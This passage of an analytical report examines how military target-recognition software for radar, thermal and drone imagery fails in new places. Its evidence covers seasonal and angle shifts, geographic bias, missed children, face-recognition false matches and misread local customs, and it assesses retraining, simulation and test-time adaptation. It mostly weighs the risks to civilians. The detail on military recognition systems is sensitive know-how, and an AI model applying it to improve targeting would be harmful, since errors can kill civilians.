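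- all the winter images of that airport, most of them with snow, using only incidence angles of 30° to 35°.

The table gives the detection rate for the most common aircraft type, first with the random split and then with the condition held out. The two networks are InceptionV3, a standard network, and a smaller one that the team designed.

| Held out of training | Small network | InceptionV3 |
|---|---:|---:|
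| One airport | 97% → 72% | 98% → 85% |
| Incidence angles of 40° to 45° | 100% → 45% | 99% → 66% |
| Winter | 100% → 51% | 99% → 53% |

Radar is called all-weather because it can form an image in any weather. In winter the satellites still delivered sharp images, but both networks missed about half of the aircraft. Pulella and colleagues compared summer and winter images of the same apron and found that snow had drifted around parked aircraft and reflected about as brightly as their tails and fuselages.

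Nearly all the winter errors were misses. Precision stayed at about 96%, or roughly one false alarm for every 26 correct detections. In the angle test, precision was 98% for InceptionV3 but 79% for the small network. For civilians, missing half the aircraft is a safer failure than flagging the wrong ones. But this result may depend on the setting, because few objects on an airport apron look like a particular type of aircraft, while many objects on a city street look like an army lorry.

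Pulella and colleagues conclude that the way the radar takes the image affects generalisation much more than the target's complicated shape does. They illustrate this with aircraft that stayed in the same parking slots while the satellite passed once heading north and once heading south. The two images of each aircraft look very different. I expect most radar engineers would agree with the conclusion, and the ATRNet-STAR results are consistent with it.

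However, average accuracy was lower in winter than at the new angles in three of the study's four direct comparisons, which tested two networks on one aircraft type and then on all four. The results therefore do not show that angle matters more than season. The winter networks were also trained on fewer images (16 rather than 25), which may explain some of their drop in accuracy.

All of these tests are small, with two to six images in each held-out test set. When InceptionV3 had to recognise all four types, its average accuracy was 95% at the unfamiliar angles, compared with 82% with the random split. The unfamiliar angles are very unlikely to have helped. The score was more likely higher because the average gives every type equal weight and the rarest type had only one aircraft in the test set. The large drops in the table are probably real, but differences of ten points between them could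 easily be due to chance.

The starting scores near 100% may also be too high. Airports tend to park the same aircraft in the same places, so a network can learn to associate a parking spot with an aircraft type. A random split puts images of the same spots in both the training and test sets, which can raise the test score. Some of the drop at a new airport may therefore come from losing this cue.

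### Larger models

A natural response is to train on far more radar images. SARATR-X took that approach and handled a change of band or polarisation better than any other method that Liu and colleagues tried, but it was not the best when the surroundings changed. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) pretrained its successor, *SARATR-X-v2*, on about 320,000 images from 17 collections, without using labels. They hid parts of each image and trained the network to fill them in. Earlier models of this kind often had to reproduce the raw pixels, including the random grain that covers every radar image. The new model instead has to reproduce patterns of contrast at several scales, which the grain barely affects.

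With only one labelled image per vehicle type, the change raised accuracy on MSTAR from 71.7% to 93.4%. The finished model came first on ten of twelve benchmarks, scoring 98.7% on MSTAR and 98.4% on ATRNet-STAR.

These results are impressive, but they give an army little evidence of how well the network would work in a new place, because its 320,000 pretraining images included unlabelled ones of vehicles from both MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR. Li and colleagues mostly tested robustness to the grain, and they acknowledge that the evidence does not yet establish robustness to a different sensor, a different resolution, geometric distortion or changes over time. Liu and colleagues didn't test resolution either, because of the cost.

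### Fog, darkness and concealment

Fog, darkness and snow affect drone cameras differently from radar, so these radar results cannot replace camera tests. Evidence on cameras comes from other work, such as a thermal-imaging study in four climates and Project Maven's results in snow.

Even the radar benchmarks leave out much of the bad weather. Liu and colleagues made most of their flights at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. They also kept the vehicles a set distance apart, so the data include no crowded car parks or tight convoys.

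Partial concealment is harder to study because someone has to label the hidden vehicle. Liu and colleagues could not label some heavily obscured vehicles, so the low woodland and factory scores leave out some of the hardest cases. Other researchers simulate concealment by setting part of an image to zero. Liu and colleagues point out that real concealment looks different, because a tree hides the vehicle and also adds its own echoes.

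### Vehicles that cooperate, and no one else on the road

These experiments change only one thing at a time, so the experimenters can tell what caused a drop in performance and how large it was. But moving a system to a new place changes many things at once. A system trained in a dry summer in one country and used in a snowy winter in another encounters new ground, weather and vehicles, and probably new flight paths. The separate losses don't simply add up, so no one can work out the combined loss from the tables above.

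Liu and colleagues also knew what each vehicle was because they had hired it and recorded where they put it. No such records would be available for an enemy's vehicles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that radar data often show targets that give off no identifying signal, which makes fully accurate labels hard to guarantee. The aircraft study is closer to real use in this respect, since operators had to identify the aircraft from the images and checked their labels against simulated ones. But if snow also made aircraft harder for the operators to recognise, some labels may be wrong in the snowy images, which matter most.

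Most importantly, these experiments hardly test whether software mistakes civilians or their vehicles for military targets, an error that can kill civilians. MSTAR consists almost entirely of military vehicles, and ATRNet-STAR entirely of civilian ones. Neither alone can show how often software mistakes a civilian lorry for an army one, and neither tests the recognition of people. Liu and colleagues combined the two collections in a test with 50 vehicle types, and the best method scored 85.2%. They report overall accuracy, which counts confusing two makes of van the same as confusing a van with an armoured personnel carrier. Even a perfect separation of military from civilian vehicles would be hard to interpret, because a network could tell the two groups apart by background or image resolution alone. The military vehicles stood on grass in images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, while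 the civilian ones stood in Chinese cities, factories and open ground in images at 12 to 15 centimetres.

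## Experiments across countries, clothing and groups of people

The radar experiments tested familiar types of vehicle on new ground. In a new country, the objects also differ, and so do people's faces and clothes, the things they carry and the way they gather. Researchers have studied some of these differences for years, but almost entirely for civilian products such as photo apps, driverless cars and passport gates. The results vary widely in how useful they are to an army.

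### Soap, beds and buildings

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on photographs of 117 types of household item. Five were commercial services, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection covering 264 homes in 54 countries that records each family's monthly income. Human judges marked a system correct if any of its five best guesses was right. Accuracy was about 10% lower in homes living on less than $50 a month than in homes living on more than $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. All six systems labelled soap from a Nepalese home as food.

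DeVries and colleagues blame the training images. The standard collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, partly because researchers built them by searching the web for English words. A system that learns from pictures tagged "wedding" in English will mostly learn what American weddings look like, and Indian weddings look very different.

Part of the gap comes from the labels, though. Dollar Street files some pots for cooling food under "refrigerators". *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the photographs so that a straw mat filed under "bed" is also recorded as a straw mat, with the description "object used for sleeping". A system that answered "mat" had identified the object correctly. Military labels have the same weakness. "Troop carrier" describes a use, and the same pick-up can carry soldiers or farm produce.

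Recognizing buildings in satellite images is closer to targeting than recognizing household soap, because planners use such images to judge what a building is for. In one task from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, software sorts satellite images into 62 types of building and land use. The images cover five world regions, and far fewer come from Africa than from the Americas. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models generally did worst in Africa. But Oceania had even fewer training images, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation.

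Even "Africa" is a coarse category, because places within a continent vary so much. *OT on the Map* (2026) regrouped the same images by country for this reason. An army that has tested its software in Kenya has only weak evidence of how well it would work in Mali.

### Newer models

Vision-language models, which handle both images and text, learn from huge collections of captioned web images. These collections still cover some countries much more than others. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses and roads. In one large English-language collection, 15 countries accounted for 77.2% of the captions that named a location. Across all the collections in the study, African countries appeared in 3.8% of captions and South American countries in 1.8%.

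The evidence on whether better models close the gap is mixed. *STAMP* (2026) tested newer image models on 1,600 photographs from Dollar Street. The models its method ranked highest were more accurate at every income level, but they gained more on richer homes. *GeoBS* (2025) found more encouraging results on satellite images, where ChatGPT and two broadly trained satellite models had significantly less geographic bias than models built for a single task. However, the more accurate of the two satellite models was also much more biased than the other, so a buyer can't assume that higher average accuracy means more even accuracy.

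Other studies test whether models can identify places from photographs. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four vision-language models on naming the city in street photographs. They were right in 56.5% of cases for a group made up mainly of Western countries and 37.4% for African countries. The gap was 26.8 points for GPT-4o and 9.7 for Gemini, and both models are now old. This is indirect evidence at best, since a model that can't tell Lagos from Accra may still recognise a lorry in either city.

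The direction of the errors may matter more. *GeoBiaset* (2026) describes earlier work in which wrong guesses about African photographs tended towards richer countries. Shaya's radar network similarly mislabelled vehicles viewed from angles it had not learned for them, giving them the names of types it had learned from those angles. If recognition software also favours the most common categories in its training data when it is uncertain, it could label an unfamiliar local vehicle as a well-photographed military one. None of the geographic studies tests this.

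National averages can also hide large gaps between regions. *IndicFairFace* (2026) had models pick out "Indian" faces from a collection balanced across India's states. In several model families, nearly half of the top 500 faces came from five states and territories. Nagaland and Mizoram, which have both seen insurgencies, supplied zero to three faces per model. The study tested face retrieval rather than recognition of fighters, but armed conflict often happens in outlying regions like these, so a test in the capital may be a poor guide to how well target recognition works there.

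One public experiment does use military targets. *SAMChat* (2025) trained a small vision-language model to recognise military sites in satellite images, using an imagery expert's labels, and included 100 civilian images to check for false alarms. That is too few to measure the false alarm rate well, because even if the model made no mistakes on them, its true rate could be as high as about 3%. In the earlier example of 500 fighters among 100,000 people, a 3% rate would mean that only about 14% of the people flagged were fighters, even if the software flagged every fighter.

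### Finding people

Errors in recognizing people can harm civilians in two ways. The software may fail to detect a civilian near the target, which makes the estimate of civilian deaths too low, so an attack that would kill too many people may look acceptable. It may also detect a civilian but classify them as a fighter, which makes them the target.

The public audits cover only the first kind of error, and they come from research on driverless cars. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 top-performing detectors missed children more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight newer detectors on 8,311 street images from Europe and the United States in *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023). Annotators marked each pedestrian's apparent age group and sex, and the team used existing skin-tone labels for the American images. The table gives the share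 of each group that the detectors missed, on average and for Faster R-CNN, one of the two best.

| Group | Average of eight detectors | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults | 23.8% | 5.2% |
| Children | 43.9% | 26.1% |
| Male | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| Female | 21.5% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 5.9% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 3.3% |

Faster R-CNN missed far fewer people than the average detector, but its miss rate was still about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, or five times as high. The overall miss rate would barely show this difference, because the images contained 19,524 labelled adults and only 591 children.

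Such a gap could distort a civilian count. If a courtyard held four adults and six children, software that misses people at the average rates in the table would find about three of each, so a commander would expect six people where there are ten. If it held ten adults, the software would find between seven and eight. Filming from a drone for an hour gives the software many chances to spot each person, which should help, but not much if it keeps missing the same child for the same reason.

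Detectors probably miss children more often than adults because children look smaller. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to take up less of the image. The 2019 audit suggests other possible reasons, which are that children are scarce in the training data and that they run, play and bend down more than adults. The explanation matters for drones, because everyone looks small from high up. If size is the main cause, the difference between adults and children might shrink at long range only because the software misses more people of all ages. Li and colleagues only counted people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so their figures don't cover that case. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) audits eight detectors by pose and checks whether the differences persist among pedestrians of similar size in the image, which helps separate the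 effect of pose from that of size.

The detectors in *Bias Behind the Wheel* did worse at night, when they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults, although the figure for children is based on only about 70 children. At night they also missed 36.6% of women and girls, compared with 33.2% of men and boys, while by day there was almost no difference between the sexes. The images came from ordinary cameras, and a thermal camera might well do better at night.

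The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found no significant difference on average, but three of the four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* cites an earlier study that found the reverse. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that dark-skinned people tend to be at a disadvantage in all the work it reviews on face-detection software. Those studies disagree about whether men or women are at a disadvantage. Radar and thermal cameras don't record skin colour, so this gap may not carry over to them.

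Clothing is the biggest gap in these audits. Li and colleagues recorded age, sex and skin tone but not clothing, and their pictures come from Western streets, so their audit can't measure how often a detector misses a woman in a long, loose robe or a man wrapped in a blanket. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* recorded leg position, which is probably the closest substitute because a long garment hides the legs, but hidden legs are only part of how such clothing changes a person's appearance.

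I expect the finding about children to hold in the same direction for drones, but I wouldn't expect the effect to be the same size, because street cameras film people from the side at close range, while drones film heads and shoulders from above. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often each detector reported a person who wasn't there. None of these audits tested whether a detector could tell a civilian from a fighter, so they provide no rate for the second kind of harm.

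### Matching faces

Face recognition matters for targeting when a system looks for named individuals. It also has the best measurements, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms from companies around the world. NIST's 2019 study of differences between groups used 18.27 million images. It found more false matches, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person, among women, East Asians, Africans, the old and the very young. These differences varied a great deal between algorithms.

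A false match can happen in a one-to-one check or a one-to-many search. A passport gate makes a one-to-one check, comparing a traveller with the photograph in their passport. A watch list requires a one-to-many search, which compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. A missed match in a one-to-one check may only mean that the traveller has to try again, but a false match in a one-to-many search makes a suspect of someone who isn't on the list.

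*Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST researcher (Grother, 2026), gives results for one algorithm in one-to-one comparisons of men aged 20 to 35. At the same fixed threshold, the algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs of different men born in Ghana.

That may sound like a small risk in either case. But suppose an army has a watch list of 500 men and its cameras check 10,000 others, all from the same country and age group as the men on the list. If m is the false match rate for one comparison, the chance that an innocent man matches someone on the list is

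1 − (1 − m)^500

That is about 2%, or roughly 200 false alarms, in Poland and about 28%, or nearly 2,800, in Ghana. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Grother notes that some algorithms don't follow this formula because their false alarm rate stays roughly constant as the list grows, so these algorithms have to be tested separately.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives results from real one-to-many searches. With one algorithm, the false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Choosing a better algorithm can therefore remove much of the difference.

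NIST cautions that these ratios depend on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so if false matches grow in proportion to group size, correcting for it only reduces the factor of 200 to about 60. NIST also warns against reading a similarity score as the probability of a match, so these scores have the same calibration problem as the confidence scores of target recognition systems.

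NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes most misses to poor photographs, such as badly lit pictures of dark-skinned people, whereas false matches occur even with excellent photographs. A better camera would therefore reduce misses more than false matches. One possible cause of false matches is a lack of people from the affected group in the training data. Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces fits that explanation.

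Most of these tests use portraits or border photographs. A drone may capture only a few dozen pixels of a face from above, and Grother shows that very low resolution can give two different people a high similarity score. Both kinds of error also rise when the head is turned, though the best algorithms now work at angles where earlier ones failed. In 2026, several matched a full-profile photograph of Grother to his 2004 portrait among 12 million others. However, that test involved one man, and it shows that the algorithms can find someone who is in the database, not how rarely they wrongly match someone who isn't.

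False face recognition matches have led police to arrest the wrong people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by March 2026. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

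Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the newest algorithms for estimating age from a face. This might eventually help a system tell a boy from a man if it has a clear view of his face, but it would not help it tell a fighter from a farmer of the same age.

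### Customs that look military

Software may recognise every object correctly and still misjudge the scene because it doesn't account for local customs. The table lists some cues that a system could misread.

| What the sensor records | Possible military reading | Possible civilian explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Men carrying rifles | An armed group on the move | Custom, hunting, or guarding animals or a home |
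| Gunfire into the air | An attack, or fire at aircraft | A wedding or another celebration |
| Loose robes, covered faces or camouflage jackets | Hidden weapons or a uniform | Local dress, dust, cold or cheap surplus clothing |
| Vehicles driving in a line | A military convoy | A wedding party, a funeral or travellers keeping together for safety |
| Many men gathering without women | A meeting of fighters | A wedding or funeral where the sexes sit apart, prayers or a village council |

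Carrying a rifle or driving in a convoy may be strong evidence that someone is a fighter where few civilians do so, but it is much weaker evidence where many do. This difference is a case of concept shift.

The cues also tend to occur together. A single wedding can produce a line of vehicles, rifles, gunfire and a crowd of men. As an invented example, suppose each of these four cues is five times as common among groups of fighters as among groups of civilians, and one group in a thousand consists of fighters. A system that treats the cues as independent multiplies the four factors, 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, and gives a group showing all four about a 38% chance of being fighters. If the four cues always occur together, they provide no more evidence than one cue, and the true chance is about 0.5%. This error is easy to build into software that scores people by adding up suspicious features.

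No public dataset or experiment appears to test whether target recognition software misreads these customs. Armies may have run such tests in secret, and a small academic study could have escaped notice.

In the nearest civilian equivalent, *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could recognise fire festivals and tell them from emergencies. Aya Vision 8B, a small open model, identified 80% of the images of Burning Man, an American festival, but none of the images of Huobajie, the Torch Festival of China's Yi people. A larger version of the model did worse on average across four festivals. Both versions also mistook an emergency for Guy Fawkes Night, when people in Britain light bonfires.

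The result is suggestive but doesn't apply directly to drone targeting. A model can fail to name a festival and still recognise that people are celebrating, which is what would matter to a drone operator. The test photographs were also the kind people take at festivals, with costumes and faces in view. A thermal camera several kilometres up at night may show little of a festival except hot spots and a crowd.

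A test of how local customs affect target recognition would need recordings of similar scenes from the same district, such as wedding convoys and fighters' convoys, labelled by people who know the difference. A judge who has never seen a wedding with rifles could label it as a gathering of fighters. In the Dollar Street study, all the human judges lived in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference to their results, which may be true for soap and spices. Without a test of customs, the main public evidence on mistaking them for hostile activity comes from investigations of strikes in which people misread ordinary behaviour.

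## Experiments on adapting a system to a new place

If an army's recognition software does badly in a new place, the army may be able to adapt it, meaning change the trained system so that it works there. The table lists five ways to do this, each of which relies on an assumption about the new place.

| Method | What the army needs | What it assumes about the new place |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on local data | Labelled images from the new place | The labels are right and cover civilian objects as well as targets |
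| Adding simulated images | A simulator and 3D models of the vehicles | The simulator reproduces the features that matter there |
| Supplying environmental measurements | Weather and soil readings, in training and in use | Its conditions resemble some in the training data |
| Starting from a broadly trained model | A large pretrained model and some labelled images | The pretraining covered something similar |
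| Adjusting on unlabelled data during use | Only the incoming images | The software is already mostly right there, and the objects belong to classes it knows |

### Retraining and forgetting

In retraining, engineers label images from the new place and continue training the existing network on them. A few images can help if the network was first trained on similar data. Liu and colleagues trained networks on ATRNet-STAR, then retrained them on five labelled images per class from other radar collections. They found that the initial training helped most when the new targets were also vehicles or aircraft.

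The new images also need to cover civilian vehicles. When Shaya added images from a new angle for most vehicle types, accuracy fell by more than half on the types left out.

Retraining can also erase abilities the network already had. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a detector to find small drones in thermal video, using three datasets in turn. The first dataset showed drones at ordinary sizes, while the third showed almost only tiny ones. After plain retraining on the third, the detector's score on the first fell by 90%. Its ability to find large drones almost entirely disappeared during the first pass through the new data, probably because those data contained no large drones.

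Mixing 300 stored images from earlier datasets into the retraining cut the loss from 90% to a little under half. Choosing the stored images at random within each size group cut it to about a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also tried penalising the network whenever its outputs differed from those of the earlier version. The detector then kept 95% of its score when it moved from the first dataset to the second. But they didn't run that step without the penalty, and the second dataset was much more like the first than the third was, so the penalty may have contributed little.

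How much a network forgets depends on what changes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports less forgetting when the conditions change but the classes stay the same. *DuET* (2025) changed both the conditions and the classes, as a new war usually would. Plain retraining kept less than 1% of the earlier performance, while a method designed for the problem kept about 88% across changes in weather and light. *IncSAR* (2024) kept the performance loss below 1% as it added new vehicle types from MSTAR, but those vehicles all stood on similar ground.

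An army can also keep the old version and switch back to it. That would work for a change of season, but it is harder for a drone that flies from farmland into a city, because the version has to be chosen in mid-flight.

### Simulated radar images

Real images of an enemy's vehicles in the right surroundings may not exist. Trautz, Bray and colleagues write that collecting images for every environment can take too much money and time, and the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center is building virtual environments to supplement real images. Simulated images also come with correct labels, because engineers choose which vehicle to put in the scene.

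In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2026) trained networks only on simulated radar images and tested them on 3,203 real ones from MSTAR. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet, one for each of the ten vehicle types, and did not tune them to match the test vehicles. MOCEM, one of the two simulators, searches each model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as plates and corners, and calculates their echoes with formulas. The other, Salsa, traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground.

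Networks trained on MOCEM images got 80.6% of the real images right, and those trained on Salsa images got 86.4%. Training on both raised accuracy to 87.9%, or about 50 more correct images than Salsa alone. Camus and colleagues attribute the gain to the two simulators making different simplifications, so their errors partly balance out. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show whether a more varied set of Salsa images would have done as well.

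Networks trained on real MSTAR images score about 99%, which is still 11 points higher. The ground that training and test images share explains little of this gap, since Shaya's network, trained on real images, scored 98.5% using only the vehicle. A better explanation is that the real training images mostly show the same individual vehicles as the test images. A generic 3D model of a T-72 lacks the side skirts, fuel tanks and other equipment of a particular tank. The simulators also simplify the physics, for example by calculating each image from one radar position, when a real radar combines echoes from many.

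Some of the errors would matter little in an attack. The networks labelled 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62s, an older tank of similar size and shape. Accuracy rises to 92.1% if both count as battle tanks. Errors involving civilian lorries would matter more, but the test included no civilian lorries.

Some systems trained on simulated data have scored higher, but their scores may depend on an unusually close match between the simulation and the test. Camus and colleagues cite earlier work that reached almost 95% on SAMPLE, a collection whose makers had modelled the real vehicles in detail. The same approach scored 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

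### Simulating the ground

Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it, so the same lorry gives a different image on tarmac than on rough soil. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. Accuracy on the real images was 77.9% with the bounces left out, 79.4% with a perfectly flat ground, and 82.3% to 86.4% across nine rougher surfaces.

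The researchers could tell which surface was best only by testing on real images, which an army may not have for a new place. Training on all nine surfaces together removed the need to choose one. The mixed networks averaged 86.5%, matching the best single surface, and averaging the outputs of five networks raised accuracy to 87%. The work needed little computing, since one graphics card produced all the variants in under four hours.

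The next test used simulated images, in which the ground surface could be controlled. Networks trained on one surface lost an average of 3.7 percentage points on the others, while networks trained on a mix of surfaces averaged 93.6% across all nine. This is good evidence that simulation can prepare a recogniser for a known physical variation, but weaker evidence that it can prepare one for an unknown place. The test surfaces had the same nine levels of roughness as the training surfaces, and the real MSTAR vehicles stood on a single field. The simulated scenes also lacked the trees and buildings that caused much of the trouble in the ATRNet-STAR tests.

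### When simulated pictures hurt

Simulated images can also make a detector worse. In *Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity*, Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen trained detectors on varying numbers of real photographs, with and without 420 simulated images of military vehicles, and tested them on 320 other photographs. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for detectors trained on photographs alone and the second is for detectors trained on both.

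| Real training images | Detection rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 21 | 20% → 41% | 88% → 91% |
| 42 | 23% → 38% | 81% → 86% |
| 105 | 55% → 74% | 95% → 88% |
| 210 | 47% → 53% | 98% → 96% |
| 420 | 64% → 48% | 93% → 97% |

Adding simulated images improved both measures when there were very few real images, but lowered detection by 16 points when there were 420. Part of that drop may have occurred because the length of training was fixed, so adding simulated images halved the number of times the detector trained on each real one.

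The row for 105 images is the most worrying for civilians. With the simulated pictures, F1, the usual combined measure, rose from about 70% to 80%, but the rounded figures imply that wrong detections also rose, from about 30 to about 110. These include duplicate boxes, wrong vehicle types and false alarms on harmless objects. An army would need to count each kind separately before deciding whether the change was worthwhile.

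### Weather readings as an input

A buried object and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, so a thermal camera can pick out the object at some hours but not when both are at the same temperature. Software that has only the image can't determine whether a patch is faint because of the hour or because nothing is buried there.

ATR-EnvI, a two-step thermal recogniser, combines thermal images with measurements of the environment. One network compresses the measurements into a short list of numbers, even if some are missing, and the recogniser uses these alongside the image. Its developers used images of buried and surface objects from New Hampshire, Mississippi, Arizona and Panama. They tested it on a climate missing from the training data, such as Panama's tropical wet climate, after training on a similar subtropical climate and on dissimilar ones. They also tested whether simulated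 images of the missing climate helped. Holding out a whole climate is a much better test of how well a system adapts to a new place than holding out random images from all four sites. The published abstract gives no scores.

The method assumes that the link between weather and image is the same in the new place as in the old ones. This assumption can fail when the new climate lies outside the range of the training data, or when something unmeasured, such as soil type, also affects the image. Having thousands of images doesn't remove this weakness, because a recogniser trained at three sites has only three examples of a site. Weather readings also give no information about unfamiliar objects. They could help software recognise a lorry on a hot night, but not determine who it belongs to.

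### Broadly trained models

A foundation model, trained on a very large and varied collection, might need little adaptation because it already covers many conditions. Inkawhich (2025) tested this idea at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*. He left each model unchanged and gave every new radar image the label of the most similar training image. The table shows the accuracy on ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types, where guessing would score 2.5%.

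| What the model had trained on before | Matched conditions | New surroundings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Web photographs (a model with 6.7 billion parameters) | 44.0% | 6.3% |
| Web photographs, then about 110,000 radar images | 84.1% | 20.8% |
| The same, plus unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR | 96.7% | 45.2% |

The largest model trained on photographs scored close to guessing in new surroundings, although it had 78 times as many parameters as the models tuned on radar images. Tuning on radar images from elsewhere raised the score to about 21%, and tuning on unlabelled images from the benchmark itself more than doubled that.

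This last result is the most encouraging one for an army that can fly over a new area but can't label what it records. However, the extra images were a random 70% of the dataset, so they included most of the test images from the city, factory and woodland, without their labels. They also showed every vehicle type in the test, whereas an army's own flights might capture few of the vehicles it needs to recognise. The 45.2% is therefore closer to an upper limit for this method than to a forecast, and more than half of the answers were still wrong.

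Real radar images also helped systems trained on simulated images recognise real ones. In another of Inkawhich's tests, the labelled examples were simulated images of military vehicles, and the test images were real. Adding unlabelled simulated images of those vehicles to the pretraining barely changed accuracy (from 59.5% to 57.9%). Adding real ATRNet-STAR images raised it to 72.9%, even though they showed civilian vehicles.

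### Software that adjusts itself

Test-time adaptation changes the software while it is in use, without labelled data. A widely used method, Tent, adjusts the network to make its answers more confident, so an image scored 60% tank and 40% lorry might move to 90% and 10%. This helps if the first answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, the adjustment reinforces the error.

Adaptation can make a system worse at flagging unfamiliar objects. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, tested adaptation on degraded photographs, half of which showed things outside the software's ten classes. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%. But the chance that the software was more confident about a randomly chosen known image than a randomly chosen unknown one fell from 78% to 70%. A military system adapted this way could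 get better at naming tanks but worse at flagging a local lorry that isn't any of the listed vehicles.

UniEnt, a method designed to keep unknown objects out of the updates, improved both measures, raising the second to 87%. However, at the threshold that best balanced rejecting unknown objects with recognising known ones, the software rejected about 90% of the unknown images but correctly labelled only 65% of the known ones.

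Repeated updates can also make the software less accurate. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) shows that this can happen when consecutive images mostly contain the same class, as they would if a drone circled a single convoy. The quantity the software was optimising kept improving while its accuracy collapsed. With badly chosen settings, accuracy was up to 66 percentage points lower than it was without updates.

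In a full collapse, the software assigns nearly everything to a few classes. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) reports that, in simulated fog, Tent classified 1.5% of images correctly and another method, EATA, 45.6%. The paper proposes storing an example of each class, occasionally checking what share of them the software puts in the same class, and resetting the software if that share is too high. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) traces some collapses to noisy images that trigger very large updates. Filtering out those images and resetting after a collapse both seem sensible, but neither would necessarily catch a slow rise in the number of civilians flagged.

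*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) analyses a simple mathematical model with two categories. In this model, the risk of collapse depends on how unequal the categories are in size, how similar they look, how fast the software updates and how many errors it makes at each step. Irregular fighters are rare and look like civilians, so the first two factors are close to the worst case. Software that collapsed would miss nearly every fighter or flag nearly everyone as one.

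Most of these experiments test software that labels a whole photograph, but a drone's software also has to find the objects in it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new conditions, describes test-time adaptation for detection as barely explored. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) says that earlier methods assume the new place contains the same categories of object as the old one, an assumption that would fail if the new place had an unfamiliar type of farm vehicle.

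### Old test results after a change

Adaptation produces untested software, so earlier test results no longer apply to it, whatever the rules on retesting require. Even a small change needs testing, because it can make recognition worse. In the thermal drone study, the weights before and after the damaging round of retraining had a similarity of 0.987, where 1 would mean that they differed at most in overall scale.

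Rerunning the old test is easy and can reveal forgetting, but it can't show that the adaptation worked in the new place. To check that, the army needs labelled local images that it didn't use for retraining. If it has only 200 and trains on 150, 45 correct answers on the remaining 50 would give 90% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. Zhou and colleagues criticise radar research for relying on single accuracy figures, which don't show how well a system generalises.

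Confirming a low false alarm rate requires a large test. In the earlier example of 500 fighters among 100,000 people, a precision of 90% required a false alarm rate of about 0.05%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would require testing the software on about 6,000 independently chosen civilians without a single false alarm. Software that updates itself on every flight would need a new test of that size after every flight. An army would need fewer tests if it froze the software during operations and tested each new version before release.

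### Surroundings and culture

The most successful adaptation methods deal with changes in surroundings. The effects of snow, soil and viewing angle follow physical laws, so engineers can simulate them, measure them or collect more images of them. The labels are also fairly reliable, because the engineers place the targets themselves, such as a tank on wet ground, and know what each one is.

None of these methods carries over easily to culture. No equation generates a realistic village wedding, so a simulated one would contain only the customs its designers thought to include. Instruments can measure the temperature but not why a man is carrying a rifle. Local calendars of weddings, markets and hunting seasons might help a little, which could be tested. Unlabelled images from the new place show how people behave but not which of them are fighters, and software that adjusts itself would tend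 to reinforce its existing assumptions.

The remaining option is to retrain the system on local labels, which depend on someone's judgement about who is a civilian. Even good judgement produces poor labels when fighters are rare. In a hypothetical example, analysts label 1,000 men, 20 of whom are fighters, and are right about 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. They correctly label 19 fighters but also label 49 civilians as fighters, so 72% of the 68 men the software would learn to treat as fighters are civilians.

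A test against the same labels would then give the less accurate system a higher score. Software that identified all 20 fighters and no one else would find only 19 of the 68 people labelled as fighters, a measured detection rate of 28%, while software that copied every one of the analysts' mistakes would score 100%.

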